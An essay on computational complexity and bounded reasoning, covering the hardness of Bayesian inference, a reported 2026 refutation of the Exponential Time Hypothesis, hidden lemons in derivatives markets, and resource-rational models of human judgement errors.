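Computational complexity theory, unlike logical induction, can be used to study how much time and memory a specific type of problem requires, and how fast the requirement grows as the problem gets bigger. Van Rooij (2018) says that *Why cognitive scientists should care about computational complexity* was inspired by an essay by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson argues, contrary to a common view, that the time needed to solve a computable problem is philosophically important and not just a practical detail. Logical omniscience is one of his examples.

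Multiplying two numbers can take much less time than recovering them from their product. Complexity theory captures this difference, which Hintikka's model cannot represent. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of 7,019 and 5,683. Anyone who remembers long multiplication can find their product, 39,888,977, in a few minutes, but getting from the product back to the two factors takes much longer. A computer can multiply two 500-digit numbers in an instant, but nobody knows how an ordinary computer could recover them from the product in a reasonable time.

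The theory's main dividing line is polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class in which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time. The panel with ten switches illustrates NP. If the alarm could sound, one suitable setting of the switches would prove it, and a reader could check it against the twelve rules in a minute.

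The general form of the panel problem is called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether some setting of a group of yes-or-no variables meets every condition in a list, where each condition offers at most three alternatives. Rule 6, for instance, amounts to "switch 1 is off, or switch 2 is on, or switch 3 is on". 3-SAT is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The P versus NP question is whether such a method exists, and it remains open.

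### A billion states in thirty small tables

Judging a real system usually involves probabilities as well as rules. A machine with thirty components, each of which either works or fails, has 2³⁰ joint states, which is more than a billion. A Bayesian network can describe their probabilities without listing every state. It is a diagram in which an arrow runs from one variable to another if the second depends directly on the first, and the arrows never form a loop. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the variables that point to it. If no component has more than two parents, each table needs at most four numbers, so at most 120 numbers describe the whole machine.

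Those 120 numbers are enough to answer any question about the machine, such as how probable it is that the pump has failed, given that a warning light is on. Answering such questions is called inference. In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. In *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag credit him with the first such proof and give their own construction, which turns puzzles into networks.

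Their method, adapted to the panel, starts with eleven variables for the ten switches and the alarm, each "on" with probability 1/2. Twelve more variables represent the rules. Each has arrows from the switches or alarm that its rule mentions, and is true exactly when the rule holds. A chain of "and" variables then combines the results one at a time, so the last one is true only if all twelve rules hold and the alarm sounds. The chain is used because a single "and" variable with all thirteen parents would need a table of 8,192 rows. The probability that the last variable is true equals the number of switch settings that let the alarm sound, divided by 2,048, so it is zero only if the alarm can never sound. A fast method for exact inference in every network could therefore be used to solve every panel quickly.

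### Approximate answers

An engineer would usually accept an approximate probability, which is often easy to get. If she simulates the machine ten thousand times with random numbers, the fraction of runs in which the pump fails will probably be within one percentage point of the true probability. But simulation works badly when she wants a probability given a rare observation, because she has to discard every run in which the observation did not occur.

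Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is also NP-hard. Adding a lamp to the panel shows how this can happen. Suppose that someone sets the switches and alarm at random, and that the lamp lights if the setting obeys all twelve rules with the alarm on. A fault with a probability of one in a million also lights the lamp. The task is to estimate the probability that the fault occurred, given that the lamp is on. If even one setting lets the alarm sound, that setting has a probability of 1/2,048, so the probability of a fault is about 0.002 or less. If no setting does, the fault is the only possible cause, and its probability is 1. A method that guaranteed an answer within 0.4 of the truth would therefore have to determine whether any setting lets the alarm sound. The same construction works for panels of any size, provided the fault is rare enough.

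After an accident, investigators want to find the most probable combination of causes. *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2015) considers four ways an explanation could be nearly right. It could be almost as probable as the best one, agree with it in some details, rank among the best few, or come from a method that usually finds the best one. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any of these for all networks unless P equals NP or, in the last case, unless fast randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP. That includes getting even one detail of the best explanation right. These results hold even for networks whose variables have two or three possible values and at most three parents.

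Many researchers in psychology model the mind as a Bayesian reasoner. When critics object that exact inference is too hard, these researchers often reply that the brain approximates it. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that the computations in existing models are intractable to approximate too. Brains may still use the sampling methods and shortcuts that modellers describe, but those methods cannot be both fast and accurate on every problem the models allow. Modellers who claim that people approximate Bayesian inference therefore also need to specify the problems on which people succeed. Levy (2025), in *Approximating Bayes?*, doubts that the claim is clear and finds difficulties with each of three ways to interpret it.

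### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some networks are easy to judge. If thirty components form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, a person can work along it in 29 short steps, carrying forward one probability at a time. Networks that branch like a tree, with few parents for each variable, are nearly as easy.

Treewidth measures how far a network is from a tree. Linking any two variables that share a child and ignoring the direction of the arrows gives an undirected network, whose variables can be arranged in overlapping clusters that form a tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest cluster in the arrangement that makes that cluster as small as possible. The standard algorithm works through the clusters and may have to consider every combination of values within each. A cluster of three yes-or-no variables has eight combinations, and one of thirty-one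 has more than two billion.

Low treewidth is therefore enough to make inference fast, at least when each variable has few possible values. In 2010 Kwisthout and colleagues argued that it is also necessary. Their argument assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. The hypothesis is that, for some constant c greater than 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on the hardest problems with n variables. This is stronger than the assumption that P differs from NP, because 3-SAT might have no polynomial-time algorithm and still be solvable in fewer than 2ᶜⁿ steps, however small c is.

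Dániel Marx showed in 2007 that, if the hypothesis holds, no algorithm can solve certain puzzles of high treewidth much faster than the standard method. The 2010 construction turns such a puzzle into a Bayesian network and raises its treewidth by at most three, so the same limit applies to inference. For a network of treewidth w, any general algorithm would need time of roughly the network's size raised to a power that grows at least as fast as w/log w.

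The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm in Anthropic's paper on 16 October with no human input. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary 18-page proof by late November.

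Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^(K × n × log log n / √(log n)) steps, multiplied by a fixed power of the formula's size, where K is a constant. Since log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, the exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c.

The 2010 theorem has the form "if a sufficiently fast algorithm exists, then the Exponential Time Hypothesis fails". The theorem is still true, but it is no longer a reason to think no such algorithm exists, because the hypothesis fails anyway. Kwisthout's 2015 paper also used the hypothesis to argue that low treewidth is necessary for three of his four kinds of approximation, so that argument is now unsupported too.

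The refutation does not affect the algorithm for networks of low treewidth. Nor does it affect Cooper's theorem, Dagum and Luby's theorem or Kwisthout's general results on approximation, which never relied on the hypothesis. These three results matter if P differs from NP, which was still an open question on 28 November (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*). If P does differ from NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can handle every network. But this does not tell us how quickly running time must grow with treewidth, which is what the 2010 theorem added.

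Fortnow points out that the consequences of a failed assumption may still be true, so networks of high treewidth may be just as hard as Kwisthout and colleagues concluded. OpenAI's algorithm also doesn't make any real judgement easier. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that it tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a problem. On the panel, the algorithm would do no better than a reader who tries every setting.

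### Hiding bad assets in plain sight

Arora and colleagues describe a market in which a seller creates hard problems on purpose, a source of difficulty that Cooper's theorem does not address. The seller holds many classes of asset. A class might be mortgages from one area to borrowers with similar credit scores. Some classes are "lemons", and only the seller knows which. In the simplest version of the model, every asset in a lemon class defaults, and every other asset defaults with probability 1/2. The seller combines the assets into derivatives, contracts whose payments depend on how the assets perform.

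Suppose each derivative depends on 400 assets from different classes and pays a fixed sum unless more than 230 of them default. Without lemons, the expected number of defaults is 200 and the standard deviation is 10, so the derivative fails with a probability of about 0.001. Now suppose the seller distributes 60 lemons among fifteen derivatives. If he puts four in each, each fails with a probability of about 0.002, and the expected number of failures among the fifteen is about 0.03. If he puts all 60 in one derivative, its expected number of defaults rises to 230 and it fails almost half the time, so the expected number of failures among the fifteen is about 0.5. The seller profits from these failures because he keeps whatever the derivatives do not pay out.

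Arora and colleagues call a group of derivatives that the seller has overloaded in this way a "boobytrap". All sales in their model are public, so buyers can see which classes each derivative depends on. A boobytrap is then a group of derivatives with more links to some group of classes than chance would produce. Such a group almost never appears in a large market that the seller has put together at random, so a buyer who found one could conclude that the seller had cheated.

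A buyer with unlimited computing power can look for the cluster by checking every group of classes that might be the lemons. With 1,000 classes, 100 of them lemons, there are more than 10¹³⁹ groups to check, so a real buyer needs a faster method. The theorem relies on the densest subgraph assumption that, for certain ranges of market and boobytrap sizes, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish a random market from one with a boobytrap appreciably better than by guessing. If this assumption is true, a seller can hide a boobytrap from every buyer who is limited to polynomial time. This case fits the fixed-facts test because the two kinds of buyer have the same facts and differ only in how much they can compute.

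The theorem also shows how much money limited computation can cost buyers. The lemon cost is the fall in the expected payment when the seller has the maximum number of lemon classes, 2n, and places them as profitably as he can without being caught. With 400 assets per derivative and four asset classes for every derivative, and with constant factors ignored, this cost is about n/5 for buyers with unlimited computation and about 2n for buyers with limited computation. It is n if the seller sells the assets directly, so derivatives make the problem of hidden lemons worse for buyers with limited computation.

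Derivatives that pay all or nothing are less common than "tranched" ones, where defaults above the threshold reduce the payment gradually. For tranched derivatives, the cost is about n/100 for unlimited buyers and n/10 for limited ones, who still lose much less than if they had bought the assets directly. The conclusion that derivatives can do more harm than good therefore depends on the all-or-nothing payment.

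Computationally limited buyers can avoid misjudging the market. If they know that they cannot detect a booby trap, they can offer a price that assumes there is one, and honest sellers then bear the cost. Buyers misjudge the market only if they take the seller's honesty for granted. How often this has happened would be hard to find out, since Arora and colleagues show that in some versions of the model buyers cannot prove that the seller cheated, even after the defaults. Their theorem is therefore weak evidence about the credit ratings that failed in 2008, which a later section covers.

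A limited buyer deciding what to believe about a particular asset faces a problem similar to one Barak discusses in *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique, or do algorithms believe in unicorns?*. A crowd of 10,000 people contains a hidden clique of 91 who all know one another. Any other two people know each other with probability 1/2. The pattern of acquaintances settles whether person 17 is in the clique, so a logically omniscient observer would have a credence of 0 or 1. An observer who cannot find the clique can start with 0.9 per cent, the proportion of people in it. Members know about 45 more people than non-members do, on average. If person 17 knows 5,100 people, when the average is about 5,000, the observer should raise the credence to about 3.6 per cent. More elaborate counts would improve the estimate further.

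Barak notes that if someone falsely told the observer that there was a clique, the observer would form credences about who belonged to it in the same way. He compares this to estimating the probability that a unicorn has blue eyes.

### Does the densest subgraph assumption still stand?

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not affect the derivatives theorem. The theorem relies on the densest subgraph assumption, which rules out only polynomial-time detection, and the new 3-SAT algorithms take longer than polynomial time.

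Other evidence for the assumption is fairly good but incomplete. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) notes that, after decades of effort, nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding hidden cliques much smaller than the square root of the number of vertices. Several powerful families of algorithms provably fail at this. *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026) reports that one of these families, the sum-of-squares methods, also falls short on hidden dense subgraphs, and that for some ranges of size and density, detecting them is at least as hard as finding hidden cliques. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) derives long minimum running times for locating a hidden dense subgraph, but it relies on a heuristic. Locating the subgraph may also be harder than detecting it, and a buyer only has to detect it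 to avoid a dishonest seller.

The assumption is not known to follow from P ≠ NP. According to *A Note on Approximability of Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph* (2026), nobody has shown that it is NP-hard to approximate the densest subgraph of a given size to within a tenth of one per cent. Barak, who helped prove the derivatives theorem, complains that the evidence that typical cases are hard often amounts to "we tried to solve it and we couldn't". Researchers could have said the same of the Exponential Time Hypothesis until October 2026, so the derivatives theorem deserves less confidence than Cooper's.

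### How often do hard cases arise?

Even if P differs from NP, Cooper's theorem implies only that every fast algorithm fails on some networks, and people may rarely meet such networks. Kwisthout acknowledges that approximation algorithms often seem to do well in practice, even when treewidth is high. He also shows that for one version of the problem, a randomized algorithm can efficiently find the most probable explanation if that explanation is probable enough. A doctor whose patient's symptoms point overwhelmingly to one disease may be in this position. Engineers can also avoid hard cases by design. Those who build Bayesian networks, for example, commonly limit the number of parents per node.

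Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, complains more broadly that applied mathematicians build models to solve practical problems, then get absorbed in puzzles about the models and forget the problems. He thinks complexity theory is probably the best example. Szeider's calculation supports him, since OpenAI's algorithm overturned a central assumption of the field without speeding up any computation a real machine could perform.

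The objection is much weaker when somebody benefits from making a problem hard. A seller of derivatives can deliberately create a difficult market, just as designers of codes choose numbers that are hard to factor. The objection is also weaker for questions about rare events, as safety questions often are. Rarity does not make a network intractable, but it slows plain simulation, which is the easiest way to get an approximate answer.

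Recht's complaint is stronger when applied to a single judgement. Hardness theorems describe how work grows as problems get larger, so they imply nothing about a panel with exactly ten switches, which a computer can solve at once and most people cannot. They also do not predict whether someone who runs out of time will judge a system safer or more dangerous than it is.

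## How limited computation gives errors a direction

A reader with no time to work through a panel's rules may rely on the maker's record instead and answer "silent" every time. If seven in ten panels of that make are silent, she will judge 70 per cent of them correctly, and all her mistakes will be on panels whose alarm can sound.

To predict the direction of errors, we need to know which shortcuts limited reasoners take. Many shortcuts are possible, so some researchers narrow the search by assuming that reasoners use ones that work well given their limited time and memory.

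### The best program for the machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, looked for a standard of rationality that a real computer could meet. A perfectly rational chess player would always make the move with the best expected result and never lose on time. No program can do both, because finding the best move takes computation while the clock is running. A program could eventually find the best move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

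In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good suggested choosing the best way to deliberate about each decision, taking into account the time and effort involved. But working out which line of thought to pursue also takes time, and is often harder than the original problem.

Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by judging whole programs instead of single moves or deliberations. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better on average in the situations the machine will face. In symbols, it is a program l that maximizes V(l, M, E), where M is the machine, E is the set of situations with their probabilities, and V is the average value of the results. A personal computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of chess programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected score under tournament rules. That program is bounded-optimal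 even though it will lose games that a perfect player would win.

Their main example is a machine that reads the addresses on letters and must send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. It has several reading procedures, and the slower ones are more accurate. If the machine knows when the next letter will come, it should use the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If each second of running time reduces the result's value by a fixed amount c, it should use the procedure with the highest q − ct, where q is the quality of the result and t is the running time in seconds.

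The best choice is less obvious when the deadline is uncertain. Suppose one procedure takes five seconds and has a quality of 0.5, and another takes seven seconds and has a quality of 0.7. The deadline is the arrival of the next letter, which is equally likely to come at any moment within ten seconds. The faster procedure has a 50% chance of finishing in time, so its average value is 0.25. The slower one has only a 30% chance, so its average value is 0.21. A bounded-optimal machine with just these two procedures would use the less accurate one.

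### Thinking at a price

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply this idea to people. They try to explain how people think by working out which mental procedure would make the best use of limited time and effort, then comparing its results with what people do. Their formula is:

best procedure = the procedure h with the highest value of (expected benefit of h's result − expected cost of running h)

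Working out an answer takes time and mental effort that the person could have spent on something else. Suppose that a correct answer about the panel is worth $10 and a minute of the reader's time is worth $1. Guessing "silent" from the maker's record takes no time and is worth $7 on average. If working through the rules takes five minutes and gives the correct answer 95 per cent of the time, it is worth $9.50 minus $5, or $4.50, so the reader should guess. If a correct answer is worth $1,000, guessing is worth $700 and working through the rules is worth $945. Guessing is therefore resource-rational in the first case but not in the second, though its errors are equally one-sided in both.

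Sometimes very little thought is enough. Suppose that exactly one of two options will win, and that the first wins 70 per cent of the time. A person who imagines the outcome once and picks the option that wins will choose the first option 70 per cent of the time and be right 58 per cent of the time. Imagining three outcomes and following the majority raises the success rate to 61 per cent, and no amount of thought can raise it above 70. Lieder and Griffiths cite a 2014 calculation by Edward Vul and others that imagining just one outcome is best when acting takes at most three times as long as imagining one. The best number of outcomes to imagine grows as the stakes rise.

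Solving the formula mentally would be harder than the original problem. Lieder and Griffiths argue that people don't have to, because evolution, childhood development and learning have usually already found a good procedure for them to run. They accept that these processes are imperfect too.

In 2023, Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer proposed a theory of bounded inductive rationality, which describes how a limited reasoner could learn what to rely on. An agent faces an endless series of decisions, such as bets on digits of pi. Simple programs output recommended choices and predicted rewards. The agent must keep testing every program and follow those whose choices earn at least the predicted reward. In the long run it values a bet on an unpredictable digit at its average payout, much as a logical inductor would, but the theory does not predict which way it will err on a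 particular bet.

### Stopping after a few samples

Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, describe a shortcut for problems with too many possible explanations to consider. Their example is a doctor who knows of eight diseases. A patient could have any combination of them, which makes 256 possible explanations for a set of symptoms. The doctor in their model considers these one at a time:

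1. Start with an explanation that the question mentions or, if it mentions none, with one drawn at random, so that common diseases are the likeliest start.
2. Think of another explanation, usually a similar one.
3. If the new explanation is more probable given the symptoms, switch to it. If it is less probable, switch only some of the time. For example, if it is a quarter as probable, switch on one occasion in four.
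4. Repeat until time runs out. The judged probability of an explanation is the proportion of steps spent on it.

With unlimited steps, these proportions would approach the correct probabilities. The doctor only has to compare two explanations at a time, and never has to add up the probabilities of all 256.

A doctor who stops early will probably miss rare causes. Suppose the true probability of a cause is 2 per cent, and each doctor considers ten explanations, which for simplicity are drawn independently from the correct probabilities. About 82 per cent of doctors will never think of the cause, and will in effect judge its probability to be 0. About 17 per cent will think of it once and judge its probability to be 10 per cent. The average across all doctors is still 2 per cent, so a large committee that averaged its members' judgements would come close to the true probability, even though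 most members had overlooked the cause.

In the model itself, each explanation depends on the one before, so a doctor who stops early stays too close to the starting point. This could explain anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just considered. Suppose the true value of a quantity is 100 and someone starts from 200. Each step of thought removes a tenth of the remaining error on average, and is worth the effort only if it removes at least 5 units. The first step removes 10 units, but the eighth would remove fewer than 5, so the person should stop after seven steps, at about 148. Someone who starts from 0 should stop at about 52. If the stakes are ten times as high, a step is worth taking for half a unit, and both people should take 29 steps and finish within 5 units of the truth. Lieder and Griffiths report that many observed anchoring effects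 fit such a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

The same model predicts that judgements will depend on how a question describes an event. Suppose a doctor is asked how probable it is that a gastrointestinal disease caused a patient's fever, nausea and fatigue. She could instead be asked about "food poisoning, stomach flu, or any other gastrointestinal diseases". Both questions describe the same event, but the second unpacks it by listing separate ways it could happen. The model predicts that the doctor will give a higher probability in answer to the second question, because she starts from likely explanations that she might otherwise have missed.

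Unpacking can also lower a judgement. If the question mentions gastroenteritis and stomach cancer instead, the doctor starts from explanations that fit the symptoms badly. In the model, food poisoning alone is more than four thousand times as probable as stomach cancer alone, and about six times as probable as a cold. A doctor who starts from food poisoning and then thinks of a cold will switch to it about one time in six, while one who starts from stomach cancer will always switch and may spend the remaining steps on other respiratory diseases. The doctor who is asked the unpacked question therefore underestimates the probability of gastrointestinal disease.

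In the model, evidence for a conclusion can lower its judged probability. Suppose the doctor learns that the patient's grandmother had stomach cancer, which raises the patient's probability of having it, before considering the symptoms, from 5 to 6 per cent. The correct probability of a gastrointestinal disease rises slightly, but the doctor's estimate in the model falls because the news makes the doctor start from stomach cancer. All these effects fade as the number of steps grows, which makes them suitable for experiments that vary the wording or the time allowed.

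### Leaning on a default

Other limited reasoners may have a specific event in mind but be unsure how to calculate its probability. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, model a person who reaches only a noisy estimate and combines it with a default, which is the answer she would have given without thinking. On average:

judged probability = w × true probability + (1 − w) × default

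The weight w is between 0 and 1, and is lower when the person's thinking is noisier. If w is 0.5 and the default is 50 per cent, she judges a true probability of 2 per cent to be 26 per cent, and one of 98 per cent to be 74 per cent. She responds too weakly to changes in the facts, which is called attenuation. Attenuation is especially severe for small risks. If engineers reduced the 2 per cent risk to 0.2 per cent, her judgement would fall only from 26 to 25.1 per cent.

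Relying on a default can be sensible. Enke and Graeber model the noisy estimate as a series of yes-or-no signals, and the default as the average of what the person believed beforehand. If her earlier beliefs carry as much weight as ten signals and she has time for ten more, w, the weight on her calculation, is 10/20, or 0.5. With time for thirty, w is 30/40, or 0.75, and she judges the 2 per cent risk to be 14 per cent. She is right to distrust her noisy calculation, but relying partly on the default reduces the noise by biasing her estimates towards that default.

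The formula can also describe a person who works out the answer with probability w and otherwise picks one at random. If the random answers average 50 per cent, a group of such people would give the same average answer as a group with a default of 50 per cent, but a single person might say 2 per cent one day and 80 per cent the next. Averages alone therefore cannot show whether people are cautious or guessing.

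The direction of the error depends on the default. Enke and Graeber assume only that the default is somewhere in the middle, and they do not offer a theory of where it comes from. They cite one proposal that people start by giving every listed outcome an equal probability. If so, the default is 50 per cent for a question that lists two outcomes and 25 per cent for one that lists four. With w at 0.5, people would judge the 2 per cent risk to be 26 per cent on the first question and 13.5 per cent on the second, even though the facts are the same.

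### Treating parts as independent

Many calculations about complex systems are possible only because people assume the parts are independent. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes this as a general method for making estimates without proof. Someone who has probabilities for two events but knows nothing about how they are related can multiply them to estimate the chance that both happen, then revise the estimate if they find a connection.

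For example, the method can estimate the number of twin primes (pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13) up to a number N. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, we should expect about N/(ln N)² twin primes. The known connections between the two events raise this estimate by about 30 per cent.

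The same argument fails for pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime. One of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair, but the argument gives the same estimate, N/(ln N)², and implies with probability 1 that there are infinitely many. Anyone who makes this mistake already has all the facts needed to avoid it. The probability of 1 accounts for chance but not for the possibility of having overlooked a connection.

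Christiano and colleagues defend multiplying probabilities as a starting point because someone who knows of no connection between the events has no reason to expect them to occur together more or less often than chance. Engineers often know of a connection. Two pumps in the same building may rely on the same power supply and maintenance crew and be exposed to the same flood, any of which can make them fail together.

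If each of two pumps fails on one occasion in 100 and the failures are independent, both fail on one occasion in 10,000. Now suppose that 5 per cent of each pump's failures have a shared cause that disables both. Both then fail on about 6 occasions in 10,000, 5 from the shared cause and about 0.9 from separate failures that coincide. An engineer who assumes independence therefore underestimates the risk by a factor of about six.

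Adding backups makes the error worse. With a third pump, the engineer who assumes independence estimates the risk at one in a million. If the shared cause disables all three, the true risk is still about 5 in 10,000, or 500 times the estimate. The engineer believes the third pump has cut the risk by a factor of 100, but it has cut it by only about a sixth.

The error goes the other way if the system needs both pumps to work. The probability that at least one fails is 1.99 per cent if their failures are independent and about 1.94 per cent with the shared cause, so the engineer slightly overestimates the risk. Assuming independence therefore makes a system look too safe mainly when its safety depends on backups.

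This is a reasoning error only if the engineer had the facts, such as from a wiring diagram showing that one cable feeds both pumps. A later section examines real accidents and financial losses in which several safeguards failed together.

### One risk, three answers

These shortcuts can give very different answers to the same question. The true probability that both of the original pumps fail is about 0.06 per cent. Someone who imagines only ten possible outcomes will almost certainly not imagine a double failure, and so will judge the probability to be 0. Someone who assumes independence will say 0.01 per cent. Someone who gives equal weight to a noisy calculation and a default of 50 per cent will say about 25 per cent on average.

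Whether a person's estimate is 0 or 25 per cent may depend on how the question arises. An inspector who asks "What could go wrong here?" has to think of the possibilities, and may never think of a double failure. If a colleague then asks how likely it is that both pumps will fail, the inspector no longer has to think of that possibility, but may rely on a default estimate. The inspector could therefore leave a danger off the list, then overestimate its likelihood once somebody names it. This conjecture would explain how both models could be right about the same person.

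People may also think of disasters more often than their probability warrants. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that a reasoner with limited attention should concentrate on the outcomes that matter most, which may be why some people fear flying. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of losing $100 and a 98 per cent chance of losing $1, and that each outcome comes to mind in proportion to its probability multiplied by the loss. The large loss will then come to mind about two-thirds of the time. A person who mistakes this frequency for the probability of the loss will greatly overestimate the risk. However, people can only exaggerate disasters they have thought of in this way, so they may still miss an unfamiliar one.

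The models predict different effects of extra time. Taking more samples, or calculating more precisely, should bring the average judgement gradually closer to the truth. But an engineer who has multiplied two probabilities will get the same answer however often she checks the multiplication. Her estimate improves only when she notices the shared cable, which raises it sixfold in one step.

Unpacking also distinguishes the models. If people start by giving each listed outcome an equal share of the probability, listing more gastrointestinal diseases should raise the judged probability of the whole group, however rare the diseases are. The sampling model instead predicts that listing poor explanations will lower it.

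### When simple rules are more accurate

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that simple rules are not always a compromise, because a simple rule that uses the most important information can be both quicker and more accurate than a complex method. If they are right, a person who uses a simple rule may not be short of computing power.

A simple, biased method can be more accurate than a complex, unbiased one, because mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. Suppose that a certain kind of job takes 110 days. One planner always estimates 100, the average for all her firm's jobs. Her bias is 10 days and her noise is 0, so her mean squared error is 100. Another planner fits a formula with ten factors to a dozen past jobs. The formula has no bias, but with so few jobs its estimates have a noise of 20 days, so its mean squared error is 400.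 More records would reduce that noise, but a faster computer would not. If the noise fell to 5 days, the mean squared error would fall to 25, and the formula would be more accurate than the first planner's fixed estimate.

Lieder and Griffiths agree that more reasoning and more information do not always improve decisions. Their formula allows for this because it does not require that procedures using more computation give better results. A rule that is more accurate and uses less computation scores higher for both reasons.

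This reply successfully defends the formula, but Gigerenzer's objection still matters for tracing errors to their causes. The first planner is always off by ten days because she uses a simple rule, but the rule was a good choice because she had so few records. An experimenter could test whether limited reasoning causes the error by giving her unlimited time with the same dozen records. If the best estimate she can make from them is still 100 days, the error comes from missing facts.

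### Can any error be called resource-rational?

A more serious charge is that a theorist can explain any error after the fact by inventing a suitable limit. In commentaries published alongside Lieder and Griffiths's article, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs complain that theorists explain decisions by limited time, memory by limited storage, and language by the effort of communicating. They warn that this freedom encourages "just-so" theorizing, and propose using one limit in every case, the amount of information a mental channel can carry. Lieder and Griffiths answer that some limits are on how much computation people can do with information they already hold, rather than on how much information a channel can carry.

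Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus argue that the theory risks becoming meaningless, because the brain's structure always limits what the brain does. They also doubt that people make good use of their limited mental resources. For example, parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords, and hundreds of people have died while taking selfies.

Lieder and Griffiths reply that they assume good use of limited resources to generate hypotheses about how people think, and do not claim that people are in fact rational. They add that a good procedure can fail badly on particular occasions, because it is judged by its average performance in the situations to which people have adapted. For example, a memory that evolved for finding one's way and dealing with other people may be bad at storing ten-digit numbers.

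Considering past environments is reasonable, but it gives theorists another assumption to adjust. If an error has no benefit today, they can suppose that it had one in some past environment. Lieder and Griffiths recommend measuring people's cognitive limits independently and judging a model by whether it predicts behaviour it was not designed to explain. They concede that researchers often have to estimate the limits from the same behaviour they are trying to explain.

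The approach has passed some tests of this kind. In one task, people chose between bets and had to click to reveal each payoff. A computer searched for the best procedure for low-stakes choices in which one outcome was much more probable than the others. The rule it found, which nobody had described before, is to look only at each bet's payoff in the most probable outcome and take the first bet that pays enough. A later experiment confirmed that people use this rule when it is best.

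Researchers have also found that people fall short of the resource-rational standard, so not every error counts as resource-rational. In one set of planning tasks, people achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time spent, and chose the same mental steps as the best procedure only about 55 per cent of the time. In simple perceptual tasks, such as judging which way most of a set of dots are moving, people gather too much evidence before they decide.

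The evidence for the sampling model is mixed. Dasgupta and colleagues confirmed that unpacking the same event can raise or lower its judged probability, depending on the examples listed. They only partly confirmed the model's predictions about time pressure and mental load.

The default formula is more open to the charge, because a single judgement can fit many combinations of weight and default. If someone judges a 2 per cent risk to be 10 per cent, the default could be 50 per cent with a weight of 5/6, or 18 per cent with a weight of 1/2. A second judgement narrows the possibilities. If the same person judges a 50 per cent risk correctly, and the weight and default stay the same, only the first combination fits, so she should judge a 98 per cent risk to be 90 per cent.

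People respond more strongly to changes in probability near 0 and 100 per cent than to changes in the middle, so their judgements do not follow such a straight line. Enke and Graeber asked participants how certain they were of their own answers, rather than choosing a different weight for each probability to make the formula fit. Participants were less certain in the middle of the range, where the formula needs a lower weight.

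## Experiments with fixed problems

An experimenter can find out which of these shortcuts people take by giving them a problem that anyone could solve with enough time, along with every fact needed to solve it. A wrong answer then can't come from a missing fact, but it can still come from misunderstanding the question. The sharpest dispute in this field is about how to tell a misunderstanding from a failure to work out the answer.

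### Seven draws from a bag

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, offered people choices between gambles. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, their survey of common errors about probability, describe three of her bets:

1. Draw one marble from a bag in which half the marbles are red. The bet wins if the marble is red.
2. Draw seven times from a bag in which 90 per cent of the marbles are red, putting the marble back each time. The bet wins if all seven are red.
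3. Draw seven times in the same way from a bag in which 10 per cent of the marbles are red. The bet wins if at least one is red.

The first bet wins half the time. The second wins with probability 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent, and the third with probability 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52 per cent. Most people preferred the second bet to the first, and the first to the third, so they picked the worse bet both times. They judged each series of draws by the chance of success on a single draw, which is 90 per cent in the second bet and 10 per cent in the third.

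Both preferences rest on the same mistake. In the third bag, 90 per cent of the marbles are white, and the bet loses only if all seven draws are white. Anyone who thinks seven reds in a row are more likely than not from the second bag should think the same of seven whites from the third, and so should avoid the third bet. Because the two preferences are consistent with each other, only calculating the probabilities reveals the mistake.

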